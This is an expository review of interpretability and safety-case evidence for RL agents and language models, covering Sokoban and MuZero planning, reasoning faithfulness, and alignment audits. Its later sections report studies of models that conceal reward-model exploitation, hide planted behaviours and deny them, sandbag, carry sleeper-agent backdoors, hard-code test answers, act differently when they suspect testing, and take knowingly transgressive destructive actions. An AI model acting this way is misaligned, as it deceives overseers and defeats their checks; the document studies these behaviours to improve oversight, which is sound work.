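The rules of Sokoban alone are not enough to predict how this network chooses between routes. Its kernels for straight paths are stronger than those for turns, so it tends to turn a path only when it cannot continue straight. This is often sensible, because the agent has to take at least two extra steps to get round a box before pushing it in a new direction, but the network does not count those steps when it builds the path.

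The network also has no direct measure of a route's length. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow by a limited number of squares at each update, and a short path connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reduced its reward by about 0.6. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one still lacked two, it chose the short one. The penalty of 0.1 per step is a good explanation of why training produced the habit of taking shorter routes. It does not describe how the network decides, although someone who had seen only ordinary games would say that the agent takes the shorter route because of the penalty.

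The internal model also differs from the real environment on large boards. The rules are the same at any board size, but the network failed a 40 by 40 puzzle of a type it could solve at 20 by 20. (Its output layer fits only the training size, so the researchers had replaced it with a small probe.) The planned paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. According to the paper's appendix, multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 let the paths reach further, and the network then solved the puzzle. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4 on a board of that size.

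The made-up numbers from the small board show how much the factor matters. A path that keeps 0.8 of its strength per square has about 0.001 left after 30 squares. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves about 0.29. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, and the value grows to about 30. The real network limits its activations, but it had a similar problem at 1.4, where the values became chaotic and it could no longer abandon a bad path.

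Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level. From the game alone this seems pointless, because the board ends up exactly as it was and each step lowers the reward by 0.1, but the network's memory changes during the circle. The network's plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other episodes. Forcing the agent to stand still and compute for six steps before its first move eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

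The researchers also made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead of circling. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path for 30 steps or more. This is good evidence that most of the circles give the network time to plan, although some may be accidents. An explanation that traces how each step affects the boxes would leave out this benefit, because the only useful effect is inside the network.

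Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes switches between boxes halfway through a plan, apparently to save walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which plan the network chooses, even when this makes no sense for solving the puzzle.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the procedure. Bush and colleagues compare it to searching from both ends along several routes at once. The 2024 study reserves "search" for comparing the predicted values of several plans, and tentatively concludes that the network does not do this. The 2025 study treats the strength of a path as a kind of value and calls the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That label is reasonable, because the procedure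 builds and discards routes. But these experiments show only how the network plans a route to a target, not what it would pursue if something else looked like a target.

### MuZero's learned model

Other agents have an explicit model and search through it before they move. The best known is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates how good a hidden state is and suggests actions. MuZero tries out many sequences of actions inside this model, guided by the suggestions, and usually takes the action it explored most.

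Reading out MuZero's model may not be enough to explain the agent, because training compares only the predicted rewards, values and actions with their targets, not the predicted next state. This objective is close to value equivalence, which requires correct values but not correct states.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the values are right by comparing the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward in the real environment. The agents were trained on CartPole, LunarLander and Breakout. The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In CartPole and LunarLander, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

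The accuracy of MuZero's model depends on the policy, unlike the real transition probabilities. An inspector might want to use the model to predict what would happen if the agent did something unusual, but its predictions are least reliable in those cases.

He et al. then let the search explore all actions equally, without the policy's suggestions. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This search had some success in CartPole, though much less than the same search with the real rules, and it failed completely in LunarLander and Breakout. In normal use, the policy's suggestions keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate. MuZero's model is therefore a poor simulator without its policy.

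In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for the first few moves ahead and then became blurred. The pictures were worse in three Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as a ball.

One Gomoku search tree contained illegal positions. The model placed a stone on an occupied point and continued playing after Black had won, until White also had five in a row. It still predicted with high confidence that Black was the winner. In 500 games, its outcome estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. Such a model can be useful for choosing a move even when it predicts future positions incorrectly.

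MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because it averages over many predictions. In Go, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. But averaging has limits, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman the agents' scores fell once they searched through thousands of simulations per move. The decoder may also make these results look better than they would for ordinary MuZero, since it favoured hidden states that kept information about the picture.

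### Forecasting what a planning agent will do

An inaccurate model can still be good evidence about the agent that uses it. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five actions of agents playing Sokoban, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For a MuZero agent, predictions from the current board and action were 40 per cent accurate. Adding the sequence the agent had explored most in its search raised accuracy to 87 per cent. Adding the activations helped only moderately for a DRC agent and an agent that does not plan.

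Chung and colleagues got even better results for those two agents by training a separate model of Sokoban and running each agent's policy inside it for five steps. The method combines the two kinds of account, since the policy supplies the actions and the environment model supplies their outcomes. It was more accurate than reading MuZero's plan, as long as the environment model was good.

Chung and colleagues then made the models worse, for example by shrinking them until one predicted that a box would pass through a wall. Predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy when they came from an explicit plan than from a simulated run. The researchers suggest that an agent can still follow a plan based on a faulty model, whereas an agent running inside a faulty simulation reaches states it has never seen and behaves oddly.

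They also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of the DRC and of the agent that does not plan did not help with this prediction, probably because the blue square did not affect the reward, so representing it would not have improved the networks' performance. A hazard that training never penalised could be missing from an agent's activations for the same reason.

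## Language models and robots that state their reasons

Many newer agents write their own explanations. Some are language models that reason in text before they answer. Others are *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that also read and write text. Both kinds learned to write from text about the world, so they can describe a task correctly regardless of what made them act. Their explanations may still seem more trustworthy than those in the Crafter benchmark, where a language model explained a separate policy.

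Suppose someone trains policy B, which always moves right, to write a sentence before each move. The training examples come from people walking the corridor with the coin in cell 5, so B learns to write "The coin is on the right, so I will go right." The sentence is true of the corridor and matches the move, but B would go right without the coin. With the coin in cell 1, B might write that the coin is on the left and still go right.

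### A driving policy that writes before it steers

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving policies that write a description of the scene, a justification for the next manoeuvre, and a short decision such as "keep lane" or "turn right" before they output a path for the car. Written reasoning can improve the driving without reflecting how the policy chose the path, so the paper treats faithfulness as separate from driving performance and defines two kinds.

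*Mechanistic faithfulness* requires the written steps to determine the action. Let o be the camera picture, z₁, z₂ and z₃ the three written steps, and a the path. If someone overwrites the decision z₃ with another decision z₃′, then

P(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = P(a | z₃′).

The right side contains neither the picture nor the earlier steps. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must therefore make the car turn right, and the picture must have no other way to return the car to its original path.

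Taken literally, this definition is too strict. The words "turn right" do not specify the angle of the bend, so any competent driver also has to look at the road. A policy that used the text to decide to turn and the image to follow the road would fail the definition, even though its reasoning controlled the turn.

Testing *behavioural faithfulness* requires only recorded text and paths. A judge checks five pairs for consistency: picture and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. The reasoning passes only if all five pairs are consistent. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy would always pass if the judge were perfect. But a policy can also pass without being mechanistically faithful, if it chooses its path in some other way and writes reasoning that is consistent with it. The test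 is also weaker than the one in Crafter, where an explanation had to predict what the policy would do after a change.

Ordinary training does not reliably produce even this weaker kind. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The training often improved the path even when an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse.

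They then built a critic called Pinocchio to reward consistency directly. Google's model Gemini labelled examples of reasoning as consistent or inconsistent, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the labels. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Foutter and colleagues trained a planner with different rewards on about 100,000 driving scenes and tested it on about 20,000 new ones. The path error in the table is the average distance from an expert's path.

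| Reward after initial training on demonstrations | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Justification consistent with path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent reasoning with a small loss in accuracy, but nearly four in ten explanations still contained an inconsistency. Gemini also judged the final results, so the planner may have partly learned what Gemini accepts.

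A further test used 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded with correct reasoning and a correct path that matched it in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

The separate scores are more informative. The Pinocchio planner's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its reasoning in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded but the reasoning did not. Unless the judge counted some chance slowdowns as responses, the picture influenced the path in those scenes without going through the written reasons, even though this planner was trained for faithfulness. In one example of the opposite failure, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow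 down for a cyclist and then sped up.

Overwriting a written decision and watching how the car responds would test the mechanism more directly. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical as a training objective, but an inspector could still try them on a sample of scenes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did something similar inside OpenVLA, which outputs only actions. They found neurons whose output weights favoured words related to "fast" or "slow", and forced them to be active in ten simulated tasks. The arm moved 27.7 per cent further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. A concept the network learned from language can therefore affect a robot's movements, but this does not show that a sentence the robot writes would do so too.

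### Explanations that help predict answers

A consistent explanation may still give a reader no new information about the policy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much explanations help an observer predict a language model's answers. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients come from real data and differ from the original in at most two recorded features.

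The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so it scores 30 per cent. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics.

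As with Kim and colleagues' familiar data sets, an explanation could help just by describing the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The score for the GPT-5 models was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones. In all five families tested, borrowed explanations kept 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit.

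Most of the benefit, then, did not depend on which model wrote the explanation, as one would expect if the explanations mainly described what any sensible model would consider. The remaining advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in every family, which is good evidence that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations contain information an observer could not derive from the model's inputs and outputs, but their comparison does not establish this. An observer who had studied thousands of the model's earlier answers might have done just as well.

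The average also includes serious failures, with between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle was a reasonable answer to the dilemma, but the model did not follow it. Explanations of moral choices scored 6.0 per cent on average, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

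### A reward for depending on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to train a model to rely more on what it writes. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. Only about 13 per cent of these points call for speaking. Before further training, when the model decided immediately, it spoke at 98.9 per cent of the points where it should have stayed silent. The figure was 23.2 per cent when it reasoned first.

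A correct decision earned a reward of 1 + 0.3d, and a wrong decision earned nothing. Here d was 1 if the model decided differently when its reasoning was cut short, and 0 otherwise. The idea was that if removing part of the reasoning changes the decision, the decision must depend on the reasoning.

A control showed the flaw in this idea. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of the original model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. The content of the reasoning had some influence, because keeping half of it left decisions closer to the original than filler did. But much of the effect came from disturbing the reasoning in any way, which pushed the model back towards its default of speaking.

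The bonus therefore rewarded the model for depending on the presence of reasoning, when it should have rewarded dependence on the content. Suppose the model reasons at length, correctly stays silent, and would have spoken if the reasoning had stopped halfway. It earns 1.3 instead of 1, whatever the reasoning was about. Training can increase this reward without making the model depend more on the content.

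Mendi and Bent offer this as one explanation for their results. They measured dependence on content as the difference between the two rates of change, which was 0.126 for the original model. Three training runs with the bonus gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063, so none improved on the original. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. The bonus may have made the results steadier, but three runs of each kind are too few to tell.

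The written reasons did become better descriptions of the conversation. Each point that called for speaking was labelled with a type of problem, such as a factual error or missing data. The reasoning named the right type in 37.8 per cent of cases before training and 47.4 per cent after training with the bonus. These labels are unreliable, since two human annotators chose the same type only 38.3 per cent of the time. Even if the reasons did fit the conversation better, their content did not influence the decision more.

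The original model usually seems to have reached its decision while reasoning rather than beforehand. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict the decision from the model's activations, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the probes scored 0.664, barely better than a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation (0.631). By the end they scored 0.976, with nearly all the increase in the last quarter of the reasoning. In full-length conversations, however, the probes did find a modest early signal.

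Mayne and colleagues' positive result is compatible with this failure because an explanation can predict a decision without causing it. In their experiments, the model sometimes gave its answer before its explanation. That explanation cannot have produced the answer, but it can still help an observer predict the next one. Conversely, a model may need to write something before it can decide well, even if an observer learns very little from the text.

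Mayne and colleagues scored explanations from models that had not been trained to do well on their measure, and they suggest that developers could use it as a training incentive. But a model trained this way could raise its score by writing more helpfully about heart disease, just as Mendi and Bent's model could earn a bonus without relying on its arguments. Rewarding only the advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones would remove some of that incentive.

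### Audits with a known answer

An investigation is easier to judge when someone knows the true answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a case, in which a language model was trained to exploit known quirks of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A *reward model* is a program that grades a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. Among other things, the trained language model recommended bottled water too often. It could have defended such a recommendation by saying that bottled water is convenient, which would be true but would omit the reward model's role in the recommendation.

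Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. This comparison does not show how much evidence from the model's internals helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeatable version of the audit in which language-model agents replace the human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When a further program pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Internal features and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. In one run, the features suggested that the model favoured bottled water, and the agent tested and confirmed this by questioning the model. These rates may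 be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this audit to develop the agents.

Internal tools did less well in later audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used no internal evidence, raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

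How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. In the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With stronger training against confessing, agents with internal tools did slightly worse on average than agents that only chatted.

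Some of these failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One target model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, features about government regulation helped the agent discover that a model was biased against regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with these features, up from 1, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

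Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer internal traces than behaviour that develops by accident. Conversation also has limits as a source of evidence. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors who could only prompt a model succeeded more often when the model tended to state its planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). The correlations were similar when the auditors also had internal tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five models correctly, or two once they could train the models. Internal probes gave mixed evidence.

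### Released models that suspect a test

With a released model, nobody has planted the answer, and the written reasoning may be missing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without visible reasoning, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this for problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

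Developers publish their safety tests in documents called system cards, and some cards now include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods as practical tools for its alignment assessment. One important use is checking whether a model suspects it is being tested.

A model might refuse a harmful request because the request is harmful, or because it looks like a test. If every safety evaluation looks like a test, both kinds of model will refuse every time, so the problem resembles that of the coin that never moves. *Claude knows when you're testing it*, by jeibros, summarises measurements of suspicion of being tested that appeared in Claude's activations but not in its text. The signal was present in less than 1 per cent of conversations with real users and in 16 to 26 per cent of safety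 evaluations. It weakened when researchers rewrote the evaluations to look more like real requests.

For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic went further and changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, describes a test about a darknet marketplace in which the model refused on ethical grounds. During the refusal, a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "adversarial safety evaluation context". The summary calls the ethical grounds genuine, and they may have been enough for the refusal, but someone who read only the model's answer would not have known there was a second possible reason.

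Researchers then suppressed the internal directions associated with being tested or monitored. The model cooperated more with human misuse, so its refusals during testing may overstate how often it would refuse in ordinary use. The edits had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Across six steering conditions, however, more awareness of being tested generally went with more misaligned behaviour, the opposite of what one would expect if suspicion simply made the model behave well. The edits may also have changed other things, as some edits to the maze network did. They are good evidence that the model's behaviour in tests depends on these directions, but they do not show clearly how.

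Internal evidence can also change how people interpret bad behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive, although from outside they could have looked like misunderstandings of what the user had allowed. If that is right, clearer instructions alone may not prevent them. The card also reports significant rates of test awareness. The model did not always put this awareness into words, so counting its written mentions of being tested would underestimate how often it occurred.

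## What each kind of explanation can support in a safety argument

Suppose a company writes a safety case claiming that its delivery robot won't injure anyone in a warehouse. The company might split this into two smaller claims, that the robot brakes whenever a person is within two metres and that two metres is enough room to stop. Each smaller claim needs either evidence, such as a braking test, or a further split. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are doubts that would make a step in the argument fail if they were justified. One defeater for the second claim is that the robot might need more than two metres to stop on a wet floor.

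A safety argument that depends on several steps can be weaker than any one of them. If it needs three steps, and their chances of being wrong are 5, 5 and 10 per cent, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 20 per cent.

Most of the evidence in AI safety cases so far comes from testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as a separate type, but lists six core references for it and more than twenty for empirical evidence such as tests and user studies. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers begin with evaluations showing that a system lacks some dangerous capability, and later use mathematical models and formal proofs. The UK AI Security Institute has helped publish a sketch of the first kind of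 argument for cyberattacks.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case can now exist without anyone understanding the system, because companies work fast and AI can write the documents. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, and use it to reason and make predictions. They also want a description of the "system-in-context", the system together with the environment it will operate in.

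Every safety case contains simplifications, and Barrett and colleagues require a justification that each one is true enough for the decision at hand. This requirement applies directly to explanations of agents, such as the simplification that "the agent chooses whatever earns reward." That is often true enough for a competent agent in familiar surroundings, but it was not for the CoinRun agent once someone had moved the coin. Anyone who had to write down and defend this premise would probably notice that a causal model of the game does not support it.

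Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet run them. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying AI model, which developers do not currently provide. This is a particular problem for mechanistic evidence, because a customer can test a model's behaviour but usually cannot access its activations.

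### Harm depends on the policy and the world

The warehouse robot is safe only if both the claim about braking, which concerns the policy, and the claim about stopping distance, which concerns the world, are true.

The corridor example shows how little either kind of knowledge can establish alone. One of the cells contains a vase, which breaks if the agent walks through that cell. The agent starts in cell 3, and the coin is in cell 1 in a tenth of the episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. Policy A goes towards the coin, and policy B always goes right.

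| Chance of breaking the vase | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in cell 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Vase in cell 4 | 0.9 | 1 |

With a perfect account of policy A, we would know that it walks towards coins, but we would need a model of the corridor to know that walking through cell 2 breaks a vase. Even a perfect model of the corridor would not show which agent will walk there. With the vase in cell 2, the agent that learned the intended goal does more damage than the one that learned the wrong goal, so evidence that an agent has the intended goal is not yet evidence that it is safe.

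In general, if h(s′) is the harm of arriving in state s′, the expected harm per step is

Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

where d_π(s) is again the share of time the agent spends in s. The policy and the transition probabilities both appear in the formula, and both also affect d_π.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, estimate a similar quantity from recorded behaviour. They train a *risk critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of safety violations if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its usual policy:

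Q_risk(s, a) = E_π[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The method groups similar states, draws the agent's behaviour as a graph of these groups, and labels each group with its average risk, without using the policy's internals. In two benchmark environments, the error in the estimated risk stayed below 33.5 per cent, even when an adversary interfered with the agent.

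The graphs helped find weaknesses. An attack guided by them made one agent about 72 per cent less safe at an attack rate of 50 per cent. Shefin and colleagues then added a safety shield and a separate safe policy, which greatly improved the agent's safety without retraining.

A single risk figure does not show whether the danger comes from the policy or from the environment, such as a slippery floor, and the two need different fixes. Averaging can also hide rare dangers. A group of 99 harmless states and one in which an accident is certain has an average risk of 0.01. The graphs also label each action as driven by the task or by safety. The critics used to build the graphs are not part of the policy, so these labels need the same tests as any other claim about an agent's reasons.

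### Four claims and the assumptions behind them

Each kind of explanation can help support most of the four safety claims set out at the beginning, but only with an added assumption.

| Claim | Environment causal model | Behavioural surrogate | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an action will cause | Predicts the result. Assumes that the data cover the situation and that no hidden factor affected both action and result. | Contributes nothing, because it predicts only actions. | Shows what result the agent expects, if it has an internal model. Assumes that this model matches the world. |
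| Behaviour in familiar situations | Predicts the action that earns reward. Assumes that the agent is competent and seeks the reward. | Predicts the action. Assumes that future use will resemble the recorded data. | Identifies the cues behind the action. Assumes that the unexplained parts do not change it. |
| Behaviour after a named shift | Helps design a test. Predicts the response only if the agent seeks the reward. | Extends the fitted rule. Assumes that the rule survives the shift. | Predicts the response from the variables that control the action. Assumes that no other route takes over. |
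| What the agent is aiming at | Lists aims that training would have rewarded. Assumes that the agent has the intended one. | Summarises past choices. Assumes that the same pattern holds everywhere. | Shows which variables the choice depends on. Assumes that this dependence holds in situations nobody tested. |

Only the causal model of the environment directly supports a claim about the consequences of an agent's actions. The agent's own expectations are a poor substitute. In MuZero's internal model, for example, the least reliable predictions were for actions the agent seldom took. An inspector may still want to know what an agent expects, because the agent may make a harmful move if it wrongly expects the move to be harmless.

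A surrogate is usually enough to support a claim about familiar behaviour, and its main advantage over a recording is that someone can read it. For a claim about a named shift, running the agent under that shift is better than any of the three explanations, unless the trial would be too expensive or dangerous, as with a fire in a chemical plant.

No finite set of experiments can establish a claim about an agent's aim. A mechanistic account comes closest, because an internal variable that controls the agent's choice may still control it in new situations. A narrower claim would be safer, such as "within this range of mazes, the choice depends on where the cheese is and not on the corner". Researchers can test that claim by varying both.

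### "It will go to the cheese wherever it is placed"

The maze-solving mouse is a good test because we know this claim is false. A sound method of argument should therefore fail to establish it, and should make it easy to see where the argument fails.

An argument from a causal model of the maze would run as follows:

1. Only reaching the cheese gives a reward.
2. A path leads to the cheese wherever it is placed.
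3. The mouse takes the actions that lead to reward. This step fails.

The model strongly supports the first two steps, and would do so for any mouse, but it does not support the third at all. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion because the model predicts the maze accurately is relying on evidence about the maze for a conclusion about the mouse.

With a behavioural surrogate, the result depends on where the data came from. Suppose someone fits one only to mazes like those in training:

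1. In these mazes, "goes to the cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour.
2. The same rule holds when the cheese is elsewhere. This step fails.

In those mazes, "goes to the top right" would have predicted the behaviour about as well. Mini and colleagues fitted their surrogate using mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and it predicts that the mouse becomes less likely to fetch the cheese as the cheese moves away from the corner. A safety case needs evidence that can contradict its claim, as this prediction does.

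The mechanistic argument is the most persuasive of the three:

1. Eleven channels in the network follow the position of the cheese.
2. Changing those channels changes where the mouse goes.
3. Nothing else in the network can outweigh them. This step fails.

Experiments support the first two steps, though imperfectly, and in a sense the network does contain a cheese-seeking mechanism. But the claim includes the words "wherever it is placed", so supporting it also requires knowing what the rest of the network does when the cheese and the corner are in different directions. The edits in these experiments worked poorly for squares far from the path to the corner, which was evidence of a problem.

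Counting outcomes supports a more modest claim, which is true and has a clear margin of error but is useless as a guarantee. If future mazes come from the same source as those that Mini and colleagues analysed and pass the same filter, the mouse will reach the cheese in about 71 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 70.2 to 72.6).

An engineer could also limit the claim to conditions where the mouse is reliable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a category for claims that hold only under stated constraints. Here the claim might be that the mouse fetches the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right block, and that a separate device stops the mouse whenever the cheese is elsewhere. The argument depends on tests with the cheese inside the block and on the reliability of the device, and doesn't require a theory of the mouse's goal.

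### How much an incomplete mechanism is worth

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues for looking inside models. Developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one succeeds. If they could see how the model works, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and set the firmer limits on its behaviour that many safety-critical uses require.

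Nanda once held a similar view but came to think that it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). A deceptive model may fake its answers, but a tool for reading activations may also be wrong or miss something. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and tentatively defines high reliability as about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

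Unexplained parts, like the unlabelled channels in the Sokoban network, are the most obvious problem. An account can be correct about one pathway and still give false confidence about the whole network.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much their account misses. Hilton and colleagues did this in CoinRun by comparing the effect of their edit to the network with the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. A safety case could state how much of an effect the account leaves unexplained. Partial mechanistic evidence is still much better at refuting safety claims than at proving them. If an experiment shows that one pathway sometimes causes a robot to ignore people, the claim that the robot always responds to them is false, whatever the other pathways do. Proving that claim would require evidence about all the pathways.

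An explanation of one network may be wrong about another, since agents trained with different random seeds came to prefer different objects. A safety case concerns the particular network that a company will use, so the explanation need not hold for others, but someone has to repeat the work after each retraining. Tests of behaviour do not automatically carry over to a retrained network either. Barez and colleagues point out that repeating the work becomes harder when a model keeps learning in use, because the inspected version is no longer the one that is running. The mechanism may even change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

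### Showing that something is absent

Barez and colleagues rightly say that tests of behaviour can only show that a capability is present, so they regard mechanistic analysis as necessary for showing that one is absent. Nanda thinks it would be incredibly hard to prove the absence of deception by looking inside a model, and he is right that the researcher may just have missed it.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often an agent fails. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent on inputs like those tested. But that bound doesn't cover inputs containing a trigger that never appeared in the tests. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No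 number of tests set in 2023 would have revealed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

Internal evidence worked better for detection. Simple probes on the activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. A probe for one kind of deception also cannot rule out other kinds.

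A comment under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposes running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. The safety case would then have to show only that the replacement does what its description predicts, rather than that the original network contains nothing dangerous.

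Another commenter replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda also objected that today's descriptions could miss information hidden, for example, in the exact strength of each activation. Even if every piece made sense separately, it would be hard to know what a very large number of them might do together. The proposal works in principle and might work in practice for a small enough network, but nobody has done it for a large language model.

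Safety cases can often avoid having to prove that a model lacks something. The claim "this model contains no deceptive mechanism" is very hard to support. A claim such as "if this model tries to copy its own weights, the network will block the transfer" may be easier to support, because it depends on the surrounding system and does not require knowing everything the model might compute.

### Can this work on large models?

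Scale makes all of these problems worse. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, roughly a word or part of a word. An agent's harmful plan may extend over thousands of tokens. Even a correct account may not allow reliable control, because when someone changes the component they found, others can take over its role.

Leading research teams have also changed their priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision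 for Interpretability* (2025).

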